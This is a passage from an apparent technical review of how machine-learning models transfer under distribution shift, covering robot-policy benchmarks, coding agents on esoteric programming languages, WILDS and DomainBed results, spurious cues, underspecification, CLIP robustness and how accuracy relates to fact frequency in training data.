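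A good method would rely less on an estimate borrowed from a similar task as data from the new task accumulated, but a neural network may not. Hernandez and colleagues found that small models pretrained on text could end up worse at Python than models trained from scratch when there was plenty of Python data to train on. They call this ossification, because the early training seems to leave the parameters in a state that later training can't fully undo.

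Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, recorded a clear case of harm in a robot policy. During training, the part of the policy that processes camera images also had to predict, from the current image, how a separate, frozen network would encode images recorded slightly later. Yu and colleagues varied whether each network had been pretrained on video or had random parameters.

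| Success rate | Targets set by a random network | Targets set by a pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's image network started from scratch | 84.40% | 71.15% |
| Policy's image network was pretrained | 97.65% | 97.45% |

With random targets, pretraining the policy's own image network raised success by 13 points. But when that network started from scratch, taking the targets from a pretrained network instead lowered success by 13 points. One possible reason is that rich targets are harder to predict, so they take up more of the training of a network that has yet to learn the basics. Each figure covers 2,000 trials, so chance in the trials is unlikely to explain the gaps, though another training run could give different ones.

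### From everyday photographs to medical images

For years, developers of medical imaging models started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, reasoning that photographs and scans are both images. Raghu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this practice in *Transfusion*. On about 250,000 photographs of the retina, a standard network had an AUC of 0.967 with ImageNet pretraining and 0.964 without it. Pretraining helped more with only 5,000 photographs, raising the AUC from 0.922 to 0.946, but a much smaller network trained from scratch reached 0.936. Pretrained networks also learned faster, though part of that speed came from the suitable size of their starting parameters rather than from anything they had learned about photographs.

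Developers have since found sources closer to the medical task. Azizi and colleagues (2021), in *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classification*, added a stage of pretraining on unlabelled medical images. Their approach beat ordinary ImageNet pretraining by 6.7 points of accuracy on skin conditions and by 1.1 points of average AUC on chest X-rays. The 2019 result also concerned networks small enough to train well on a medical dataset alone. The policy that Yu and colleagues tested has an image network with about 5 billion parameters, and it lost 13 points or more when that network started from scratch. The small benefit of ImageNet for medical images was therefore found with one source, one group of targets and networks of that period, and it is weak evidence about pretraining in general.

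### Robot policies on slightly changed tasks

LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, has become the usual test for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Recent models succeed in well over 90% of trials. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that each test task has the same instruction, background, objects and goal as in training, with the objects moved by amounts too small to see.

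Zhou and colleagues changed one feature of the scene at a time. In one task, the instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. The arm also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd".

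Moving the object reduced success rates the most. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. π0.5, a later version of π0 with more varied training data, still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units. On the full benchmark, all three models' success rates fell close to zero when positions or tasks changed, except that π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time with new positions in one of the four groups of tasks. Policies also failed at new combinations of familiar tasks. For example, a policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when told to do one and then the other.

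Models coped better with recoloured objects and reworded instructions, though Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this stability to the models making little use of either. The result with the nonsense instruction is weaker evidence of a general defect than it seems, because if each training scene comes with only one instruction, the image alone determines what to do and a policy can ignore the words without doing worse in training. Similarly, CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level could ignore the coin in training because it was always there.

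π0.5 does use the words on some other tasks. When Lee and colleagues replaced its instructions with random text of the same length, its success fell from 64% to 34% at picking out a fruit and from 32% to 16% at inserting a flower. Mimic-Video, a policy built on a video generator, did no worse with random text, but it had succeeded in only 8% and 18% of trials to begin with.

### Results by type of change

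Fei and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, *LIBERO-Plus*, with seven types of change. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position cut some models' success rates from 95% to below 30%.

Models published in 2026 do much better. In *Libra-VLA*, Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested their model before and after fine-tuning it on altered scenes. The table compares it with OpenVLA-OFT (an improved OpenVLA) and ABot-M0, which had the best average among the twelve models Lee and colleagues compared. Figures are success rates in per cent. The averages weight each type of change equally, so they differ slightly from some published ones.

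| Change | OpenVLA-OFT, no training on changes | ABot-M0, no training on changes | Libra-VLA, no training on changes | OpenVLA-OFT+, fine-tuned on changes | Libra-VLA, fine-tuned on changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4 | 60.4 | 68.9 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Arm's starting state | 31.9 | 67.9 | 48.8 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| Wording of instruction | 79.5 | 86.4 | 92.7 | 85.8 | 83.2 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 96.2 | 97.9 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
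| Background | 93.3 | 91.6 | 93.4 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| Image noise | 75.8 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 93.7 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 82.6 | 77.5 | 77.6 | 75.3 |
| Average | 71.4 | 81.6 | 80.8 | 80.7 | 82.6 |

These models handle new lighting and backgrounds almost as well as the original scenes, without training on the changes. They are much weaker when the camera position or the arm's starting position changes. All three models score between 97.1% and 98.6% on the unaltered LIBERO tasks, so the standard test could not have shown these differences.

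Fine-tuning on the changes nearly solved the camera problem for both models that had it. It did not help with changes to the arm's starting state, where both scored slightly lower than before. This may be because a new camera angle alters only the image, while a new starting position also requires a different movement. Libra-VLA also lost nearly 10 points on reworded instructions, so its average rose by less than two points. The fine-tuned scores also measure something different from the others. Training on many camera angles may make a model more useful in a factory, but its success with another angle is then no longer evidence of transfer to a kind of change absent from its training.

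A model can also improve without such training by learning differently from the same recordings. ImageWAM, a policy based on an image generator, learns to generate an image of the near future while it learns to act. Yu and colleagues kept the policy, data and training budget fixed, but had the policy predict a frozen network's encoding of the future image. Success rose from 92.9% to 96.8% on LIBERO and from 65.3% to 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus. Predicting an encoding of the current image gave only 69.7% on LIBERO-Plus, so most of the gain there came from predicting the future. Their best model, built on a vision-language model, reached 81.1%. The LIBERO-Plus results come from a fixed sample of 1,506 altered tasks and have a margin of error of about two points either way.

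The newer models in the table have results only on *LIBERO-Plus*, which alters positions differently from *LIBERO-PRO*, so these scores don't show that the failures in *LIBERO-PRO* have gone away.

### Programming in rare languages

Similar tasks can also differ in notation. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) tested five leading models on the same 80 short programming problems in different programming languages. The problems ranged from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list, and a solution counted only if it passed all six tests.

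The best models solved every problem in Python and in JavaScript. They solved between 0% and 11% in five "esoteric" languages, which are strange by design. Brainfuck programs are written with eight symbols that mostly move a pointer along a row of cells and add or subtract one. Befunge-98 programs run in four directions across a grid. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything from a few abstract functions, and Shakespeare programs are written as plays. The top score, 11.2%, was nine problems in Befunge-98. No model solved a problem outside the easiest quarter of the set in any of the five languages.

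The models' prompts included the documentation for each language. Adding three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. In the most successful set-up, a model could revise its program up to five times after seeing the error messages and the expected output. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs ran but gave wrong answers. Every attempt in Whitespace failed before it ran, usually because the model had included visible characters.

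### Writing programs that write programs

Three months later, the same problems gave very different results. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents, models that can edit files and run commands. The study dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run programs any number of times and had three attempts at the hidden tests for each problem.

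GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 98.8% of the problems in Brainfuck and all of them in the other three languages. In the earlier study, the same model at the same setting had solved at most 6.2% in Brainfuck and none in Whitespace. Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 80% and 100% in each language. Weaker agents still solved fewer problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, solved 81% in Whitespace but no more than 7.5% in any other language.

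In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly, then ran the result and corrected the generator. Brainfuck has no variables, so an author must remember which cell holds which number and where the pointer is. A Python generator can name each cell and reuse a number-printing routine in later problems. To add two integers, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the tests. It then wrote a generator that produced a correct program of 24,500 characters.

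Nothing in the instructions suggested this method. To find out how much it mattered, Sharma and colleagues forbade it:

| Agent | Brainfuck problems solved with Python generators | Without generators |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 of 80 | 27 of 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 of 80 | 29 of 80 |

Success in Befunge-98 also fell sharply. The comparison slightly overstates the method's effect, because the agents lost general access to the command line in these runs too. Generators in JavaScript worked about as well as those in Python. With generators in Rust, Opus solved nine fewer problems, while GPT-5.4 solved no fewer.

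Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems in Brainfuck, compared with five in the March study. Part of the improvement therefore came from a long working session with files and repeated tests, and most of the rest came from the generators.

Sharma and colleagues gave weaker agents written advice based on what Opus had done, but it made little difference. They then supplied working Python routines for building generators, without solutions to any of the problems. In Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku rose only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use routines that they could not build themselves, while Haiku could hardly use them at all.

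### Scarcity or deliberate difficulty

Sharma and Chopra give two explanations for the low scores in March and do not settle on one. When describing the test's design, they call the deliberately exotic syntax the more important cause. In a later appendix, they argue that scarcity of training data is decisive, but accept that they have no causal test. They estimate how much of each language was in the training data by using its number of public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, which was 684,596 for Python.

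| Language | GitHub projects | Best score in March | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 15.0% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 70.0% | 100% |

Among the five rare languages, these counts do not predict success. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace, but in March it had the best score and Whitespace had the worst. Sharma and Chopra group Befunge-98 with the better-supplied languages and Whitespace with the scarcer ones, which makes the pattern of errors look more like an effect of scarcity than the counts justify. In the agent tests, Brainfuck was the hardest language for Sonnet, although it was by far the most common of the five. The length and fragility of the programs fit the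 agents' results better. Solutions in Whitespace and Shakespeare are often short or structured enough to write directly, whereas one mistake in a long Brainfuck program can break everything after it.

According to the appendix, difficulty alone can't be the cause, since models have solved olympiad problems and open questions in mathematics. But Brainfuck is hard in a different way from those problems, which require ideas. A Brainfuck program requires writing thousands of symbols without a mistake, and a person who understood the language perfectly would also struggle to do that without running the code.

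Scarcity probably still matters. The comparison with Python is too lopsided to rule it out, and lack of familiarity also causes trouble in ordinary languages. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* compares five models in four ordinary languages, Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, controlling for problem difficulty. In the languages less familiar to them, the models repeatedly wrote programs that did not compile, and some worked out a solution in Python first. A decisive test, which Sharma and Chopra themselves propose, would use invented languages of equal complexity and vary the number of examples of each in the training data. The March result shows that models could not write the esoteric languages unaided, but until someone runs that test, it is unclear how much of the failure came from missing data.

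### Games built to be unfamiliar

Another way to test transfer is to invent tasks that nobody could have trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation did this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of simple games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a player who needs many more gets little credit for finishing a game.

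At the launch in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while frontier models scored under 1%. Later models may score higher.

A high score on such a test would also be hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell practice on similar games from better general reasoning unless they know what the model trained on. Individual games may still be new to a model, but the format is now public, and developers can build similar games to train on. Such practice would make the next game easier, as it would for a person.

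### Which similarities predicted transfer

How similar two tasks looked to a person predicted very little about how well a policy would transfer between them. Moving a bottle a short distance from its usual place cut two policies' success rates to zero, while a new background, which changes far more of the image, hardly affected the better models.

Systems with similar scores on the original task can score very differently on a related one. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, a policy called FastWAM beat ImageWAM by 97.0% to 92.9% on LIBERO but lost by 55.3% to 65.3% on LIBERO-Plus. The gap was even larger between two coding agents. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 79.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real Python projects, but Sharma and colleagues report that they averaged 11.3% and 86.9% in the four rare languages.

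Transfer was more likely when the correct response stayed the same. Unlike a new starting position, new lighting does not alter where the arm should go. Cyclones in different oceans obey the same physics, which may be why FourCastNet could forecast strong storms in one ocean after training on them in another. A new camera viewpoint was a partial exception, because it leaves the task unchanged but alters how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room, and models had to be trained on that change.

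What a model was pretrained on also predicted which new demands it could meet. Lee and colleagues had five policies stack four cubes with a real robot arm, first in any order and then in a colour order given by the instruction. The scores of two policies built on video generators fell from 67.5% to 42.0% and from 64.0% to 39.5%. Two policies built on vision-language models were no better at stacking in any order, with 63.5% and 59.5%, but their scores did not fall when they had to follow the instructed order.

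The strongest coding agents transferred their skill by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. To do this, an agent must be able to translate reliably between the two tasks and find mistakes easily. An interpreter reports an error within seconds, and an agent can try again hundreds of times before anyone relies on the program. A model that reads X-rays at a new hospital gets no such feedback unless someone there supplies labels. Even a few labels are a better guide to whether the model will work there than any judgement of how similar the two hospitals seem.

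## Benchmarks that compare many models on changed data

A shift benchmark keeps the task the same but changes where the data come from. Researchers publish fixed training and test sets so that anyone can train a model and report its score. They can then compare hundreds or thousands of models on the same change and see whether those that do well on familiar data also do well on data from other sources.

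### Tumour slides from five hospitals

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets from real applications in which the test data differ from the training data. One of them, Camelyon17, consists of about 450,000 small images cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. A model must decide whether the centre of each image contains breast cancer that has spread. Half the images do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

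Three hospitals supply the training data, the fourth supplies a validation set for choosing settings, and the fifth supplies the test set. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital because its images looked the most distinctive. Most of the variation between the hospitals comes from how they stain tissue. A standard network, trained ten times, averaged 93.2% on held-out images from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

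The fall from 93.2% to 70.3% may overstate the effect of changing hospitals, because the held-out images came from the same 30 slides as the training images. The fifth hospital's slides might also be harder to read. To check this, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The test slides were the same, so a lack of relevant training data accounts for about 12 points of the fall, and probably more, since one slide is a small sample of a hospital.

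Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the change in data caused a large drop in performance. They left out several where it did not, such as one for recognising objects in driving scenes from new places. WILDS therefore shows that ordinary changes of place, time or equipment can greatly reduce performance, but not how often they do.

### Specialised methods and fair tuning

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training data and ignores which hospital an image came from. Many specialised methods use that information. CORAL penalises a network if the averages and correlations of its internal features differ between hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) favours features for which the same final classifier is best at every hospital. Group DRO minimises the loss on the group where it is highest.

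The table gives results for half of the WILDS datasets. The last column shows the best of the three specialised methods.

| Dataset | What changes | Ordinary training, in-distribution | Ordinary training, OOD | Best specialised method, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 (Group DRO) |
| Wildlife photographs | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 (CORAL) |
| Satellite images | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 (CORAL) |
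| Code completion | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 (CORAL, Group DRO) |
| Toxic comments | Group mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 (Group DRO) |

The scores use different measures, so only comparisons within a row make sense. Ordinary training did best on eight of the ten datasets. The large exception was toxic comment detection, where the OOD figure is accuracy on the demographic group where the model does worst. Every group appears in that dataset's training data, so a method that gives more weight to a neglected group has examples to learn from.

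Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) reached a similar conclusion with DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets on which they compared nine methods. Each method has settings to choose, which is difficult when the target data are supposed to be unseen. If a researcher tunes a new method using its target scores and compares it with an untuned method, the new one can appear better even when it isn't. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied the same three rules for choosing settings to every method, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results on all seven datasets.

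Later work mostly supports this. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports clear gains from specialised methods only when a misleading cue in the training data was so strong that ordinarily trained models relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it reversed. Even then, the specialised methods did much worse than an ideal model that ignored the cue.

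More recent methods do somewhat better. PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and a model trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average scores of 83.8% for ordinary training, 83.5% for CORAL, 81.1% for IRM, and between 85.2% and 87.3% for newer methods. The best of these, GMoE, also divides parts of the network into specialised sub-networks, so its gain does not come from the training rule alone. It beat ordinary training by nearly eight points on cartoons but scored slightly lower on sketches, at 76.7% against 77.1%. Ordinary training scored 95.9% on photographs, so no method's gain comes close to closing the gap between styles.

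Rankings of methods also depend on the benchmark. Many older benchmarks have only a handful of groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) used software to repaint pictures in different styles, producing 4,800 combinations of subject and style. As the number of groups grew, the simple method of balancing them remained competitive, but the order of the other methods changed.

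The type of model can also matter for data in tables. Dimitriadis and colleagues searched the interior of 40 datasets for the regions whose removal would do the most damage, removed them, and tested models on the missing cases. A model that adds up smooth curves for single features and pairs of features lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. This test covers only diversity shift, so it does not show how well either model performs when a misleading cue no longer predicts the answer.

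### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary training does well in these comparisons partly because changes that improve a model on familiar data usually improve it on changed data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues documented this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. For each pair of datasets, they plotted the models' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution.

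They first stretched both scales with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which turns an accuracy into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On these scales, the models usually lay close to a straight line,

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

For example, if a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets 78% on the new data, and one with 95% gets 87%. A five-point improvement on familiar data therefore comes with a nine-point improvement on the new data.

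The fit was often very tight. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a remake of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Error bounds from learning theory allow far more scatter. This regularity has encouraged researchers to try to predict OOD accuracy without labels.

Miller and colleagues also trained models on random samples of 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. These models lay on the same line as those trained on all of it. Training on less data therefore lowered in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy together, and adding more data of the same kind raised OOD accuracy only as much as the line predicted.

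Camelyon17 was an exception, because models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from the fifth hospital. The fit was also loose (0.536) for wildlife classifiers trained from scratch, and adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs weakened the fit.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which models with better in-distribution scores did worse on changed data. They noted that others may have missed this because researchers commonly keep only the version of a model with the best in-distribution score, and so may discard the versions that do best on changed data.

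### Wrong labels and misleading cues

Two common flaws in training data can together reverse the usual positive relation between accuracy on in-distribution data and accuracy on changed data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading cue to the label. They also corrupted each label with a probability of one half. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on the changed test images. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the labels were noisy and the networks had not memorised them all.

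To fit a wrong label, a network has to use details unrelated to the object in the image. Using these details may do little harm while the data stay the same, but if the details change, the predictions change too. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance of getting a previously correct case wrong after the shift is at least 1 − e^(−Γ). Γ grows with k, the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. In a simple case, Γ is k/50 because these features have equal weights, the classifier's margins are negligible, and the mean shift in each feature is in the harmful direction and equals a fifth of the shift's standard deviation. The chance of such an error is then at least 39% with 25 irrelevant features and 86% with 100.

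In their simulations with a linear classifier, a larger training set always raised in-distribution accuracy, but it lowered out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy if some labels were wrong, because there were more wrong labels to memorise. In Feldman's model, memorising lone examples improves accuracy on future cases from the same distribution, whereas here memorising lowers accuracy on a different one. In the image experiments, however, the relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy reversed only with a lot of label noise. In a second experiment, with coloured digits, the relation stayed positive at low noise levels.

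### Tests in which the cue still works

Models trained without any protection against misleading cues do surprisingly well on shift benchmarks, even though such cues seem to be common. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are flawed, because the cue often still predicts the correct answer in the test data.

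Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on the mark that a portable scanner leaves on its images. It is right 90% of the time at the training hospital and 85% at the test hospital. A second classifier relies on how the lungs look and is right 80% of the time at both. The first classifier scores higher at both hospitals, so a researcher might conclude that relying on the mark does no harm. At a third hospital, where the mark is unrelated to pneumonia, the first classifier is right only half the time.

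Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive the conditions under which a change of data exposes reliance on a cue. They show that when those conditions hold, "accuracy on the line", the strong positive correlation across models between accuracy on the original data and on the changed data, disappears. A benchmark with this correlation is therefore probably unable to detect reliance on the cue. They audited leading datasets and found the correlation in most of them, including many in DomainBed and WILDS. They suggest looking for events that abruptly change the cues, such as a pandemic.

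Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a dataset of collapsed lungs. Many of the images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A classifier that relies on the tube will miss the undiagnosed patients who need the classifier.

It is fair to call these benchmarks misspecified if they are meant to test reliance on cues. They can still be good tests for a developer whose deployment data resemble the test data. At the second hospital in the example, the classifier that uses the mark is more accurate.

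Pooling all the images in a test set can also hide failures on some of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 chest X-ray classifiers on four public collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.86. They then searched for a subset that made this correlation as negative as possible, and found one of 55,000 images where it was −0.60. On these images, about three quarters of the test set, classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to be less accurate.

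Searching so many possible subsets could produce a negative correlation by chance, so the team chose the images with one group of classifiers and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficult images alone do not explain the negative correlation. The subsets also had some medical meaning, since classifiers with better overall results did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. The size of the problem varies widely. In PACS, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of 3,929 images.

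### Equal scores, different models

When a cue works throughout the training data, several models look equally good to developers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally strong held-out results that behave differently in use. Small chance differences in training, rather than the developer's data and instructions, determine which of these models the procedure produces.

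D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, 24 times as large. The team found similar differences in medical imaging and language models, including eye-disease classifiers that gave differing results on images from a type of camera absent from training.

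Camelyon17 has the same problem. Across ten networks trained with identical settings but different random seeds, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Some of these networks did well at every hospital, but Koh and colleagues could not reliably identify them using only the training and validation data.

A validation set with correct labels can help in choosing a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares methods for correcting models that rely on a misleading cue. On one difficult image dataset, models with similar validation scores differed noticeably on the test groups, even with correct cue labels, but the model with the best validation score was still the best on the test. When an automatic method supplied the cue labels, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random.

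Underspecification can also lead every copy to the same poor solution, if that solution is easier to learn. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in prostate tissue from either standard stained images or infrared images of the same tissue. On new patients, the infrared classifiers reached 76.4%, compared with 83.9% for those using stained images. Yet the infrared images contained enough information to do better. When another network converted them into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on these reached 83.2%.

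The infrared classifiers made little use of the shape of the tissue. When Oh and colleagues replaced each infrared image with its average spectrum and retrained, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Current general-purpose methods for making networks robust did not solve the problem. Without the matching stained images, 76.4% might have looked acceptable.

### Pretraining on web data

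Models pretrained on web data seemed at first to depart from the linear trend between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on changed data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such model, CLIP, and compared it with a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet photographs. CLIP scored 60.2% on sketches, compared with 25.2% for the standard network, and 72.3% on household objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with 32.6%.

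CLIP differed from the standard network in several ways, any of which might have made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested five possible causes: the amount of data, its variety, the use of text in training, the use of text in testing, and the loss function. In one experiment, they recovered the original captions of more than 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP-style model on them. The model was no more robust than an ordinary classifier of the same accuracy. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause and that the other four contributed little or nothing.

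Varied training data might help because a model learns more general features from it, or simply because it includes the kinds of image in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed the training images most similar to the test images and retrained CLIP. Its performance fell on some tests but remained high overall, which favoured the first explanation. However, the 2024 experiment that trained CLIP only on natural images showed that much of its skill with sketches depends on having seen other sketches, though these need not be near-copies of the test sketches.

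Standard benchmarks may be too easy for models like CLIP. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the domains in these benchmarks are not well separated, and suggests that CLIP's high scores may come from contaminated pretraining data.

Nobody can list the kinds of object that are missing from web data, so *OODBench* instead uses common kinds of object that are either marginal to the scene or unusual in form. It has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. Its developers found these objects using several models that score how well an image matches a description. Objects that all these models matched poorly went into a hard set of about 18,000 items, and those that only some of them matched poorly went into an easier set of 22,000. People then checked the selection. Ten leading vision-language models, including closed commercial ones, did notably worse on these items than on ordinary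 ones.

This is good evidence that web-scale training leaves weaknesses even with common objects, but weaker evidence that missing data causes them, because the developers selected items that related models found hard. Anyone would also find an object harder to recognise when it is half hidden or at the edge of a picture. With Camelyon17, retraining on one slide from the test hospital helped distinguish images that were difficult from images that were only unfamiliar, but outsiders cannot retrain a closed model.

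### Cause and contamination

Scores for many trained models can reveal a pattern but rarely its cause, because the models differ in several ways at once. CLIP's lead over the ImageNet network was equally consistent with all five explanations that Fang and colleagues tested, and only retraining could distinguish them. Accuracy on the line has the same limitation. Accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the changed data rise together in existing models, but a new method that raises the first may not raise the second, as Sanyal and colleagues found when networks memorised wrong labels.

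Contamination makes even the scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model recognises 90% of sketches in styles it has seen and 40% of sketches in new styles. If 80% of the test sketches are in familiar styles, it scores 80%. This is a fair estimate of its accuracy on more sketches from the same sources, but it is twice the model's accuracy on new styles.

The same test can be out-of-distribution for one model and in-distribution for another. ImageNet contains few sketches, so for networks trained on it, a test on sketches measured how well they handled an unfamiliar style. For CLIP, whose training data included more sketches, the test partly measured ordinary learning from examples. Published test images also tend to end up in training data later collected from the web. Researchers can rule out copies by taking new pictures after a model's training has finished, but the model may still have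 trained on millions of similar ones.

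## Studies that relate performance to frequency in the training data

When a model's training data are public, researchers can count how often each tested fact or object occurs in the data, which makes test scores easier to interpret. They group the test questions by that count and plot accuracy against it. If accuracy is low where the count is low, a shortage of examples may be the reason.

### Counting facts and objects

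Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared language models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of relevant training documents. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. To find these documents, they ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, on 2.1 terabytes of text. BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were.

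Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, extended the method to images. They counted the training examples in which both picture and caption contained each of 4,029 concepts, mostly kinds of object. They checked both because in 5% to 36% of examples, depending on the dataset, picture and caption had no concept in common. They then tested 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators. Performance on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its count. The evidence is weaker for the generators, because one of the main measures was how attractive their pictures were.

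This log-linear relation has the form

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of relevant examples and b is the gain from ten times as many. BLOOM's results correspond roughly to a = 15 and b = 10, in percentage points. Going from 25% to 35% then takes 90 more documents about a fact, the next 10 points take 900 more, and the 10 after that take 9,000. Equal gains in accuracy need exponentially more examples. If developers doubled the whole corpus and everything in it became twice as common, accuracy would rise by only 3 points.

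The line can't continue forever, since it would pass 100%. A power law like the one Hestness and colleagues measured also fits the same two BLOOM figures, with an exponent of 0.07. The two curves differ by less than 2 percentage points between 10 and 10,000 documents, but at 10 million the straight line predicts 85% and the power law 73%. The data support the claim that linear gains in accuracy require exponentially more data over the range that researchers measured, but provide little evidence about what happens beyond it.

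More web data of the same kind has the same gaps. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the correlations between the rankings were 0.87 to 0.97. Udandarao and colleagues found that over two thirds of their concepts were almost absent from the image datasets, relative to the datasets' size, and that mostly the same concepts were rare in each.

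### Newer models and rare words

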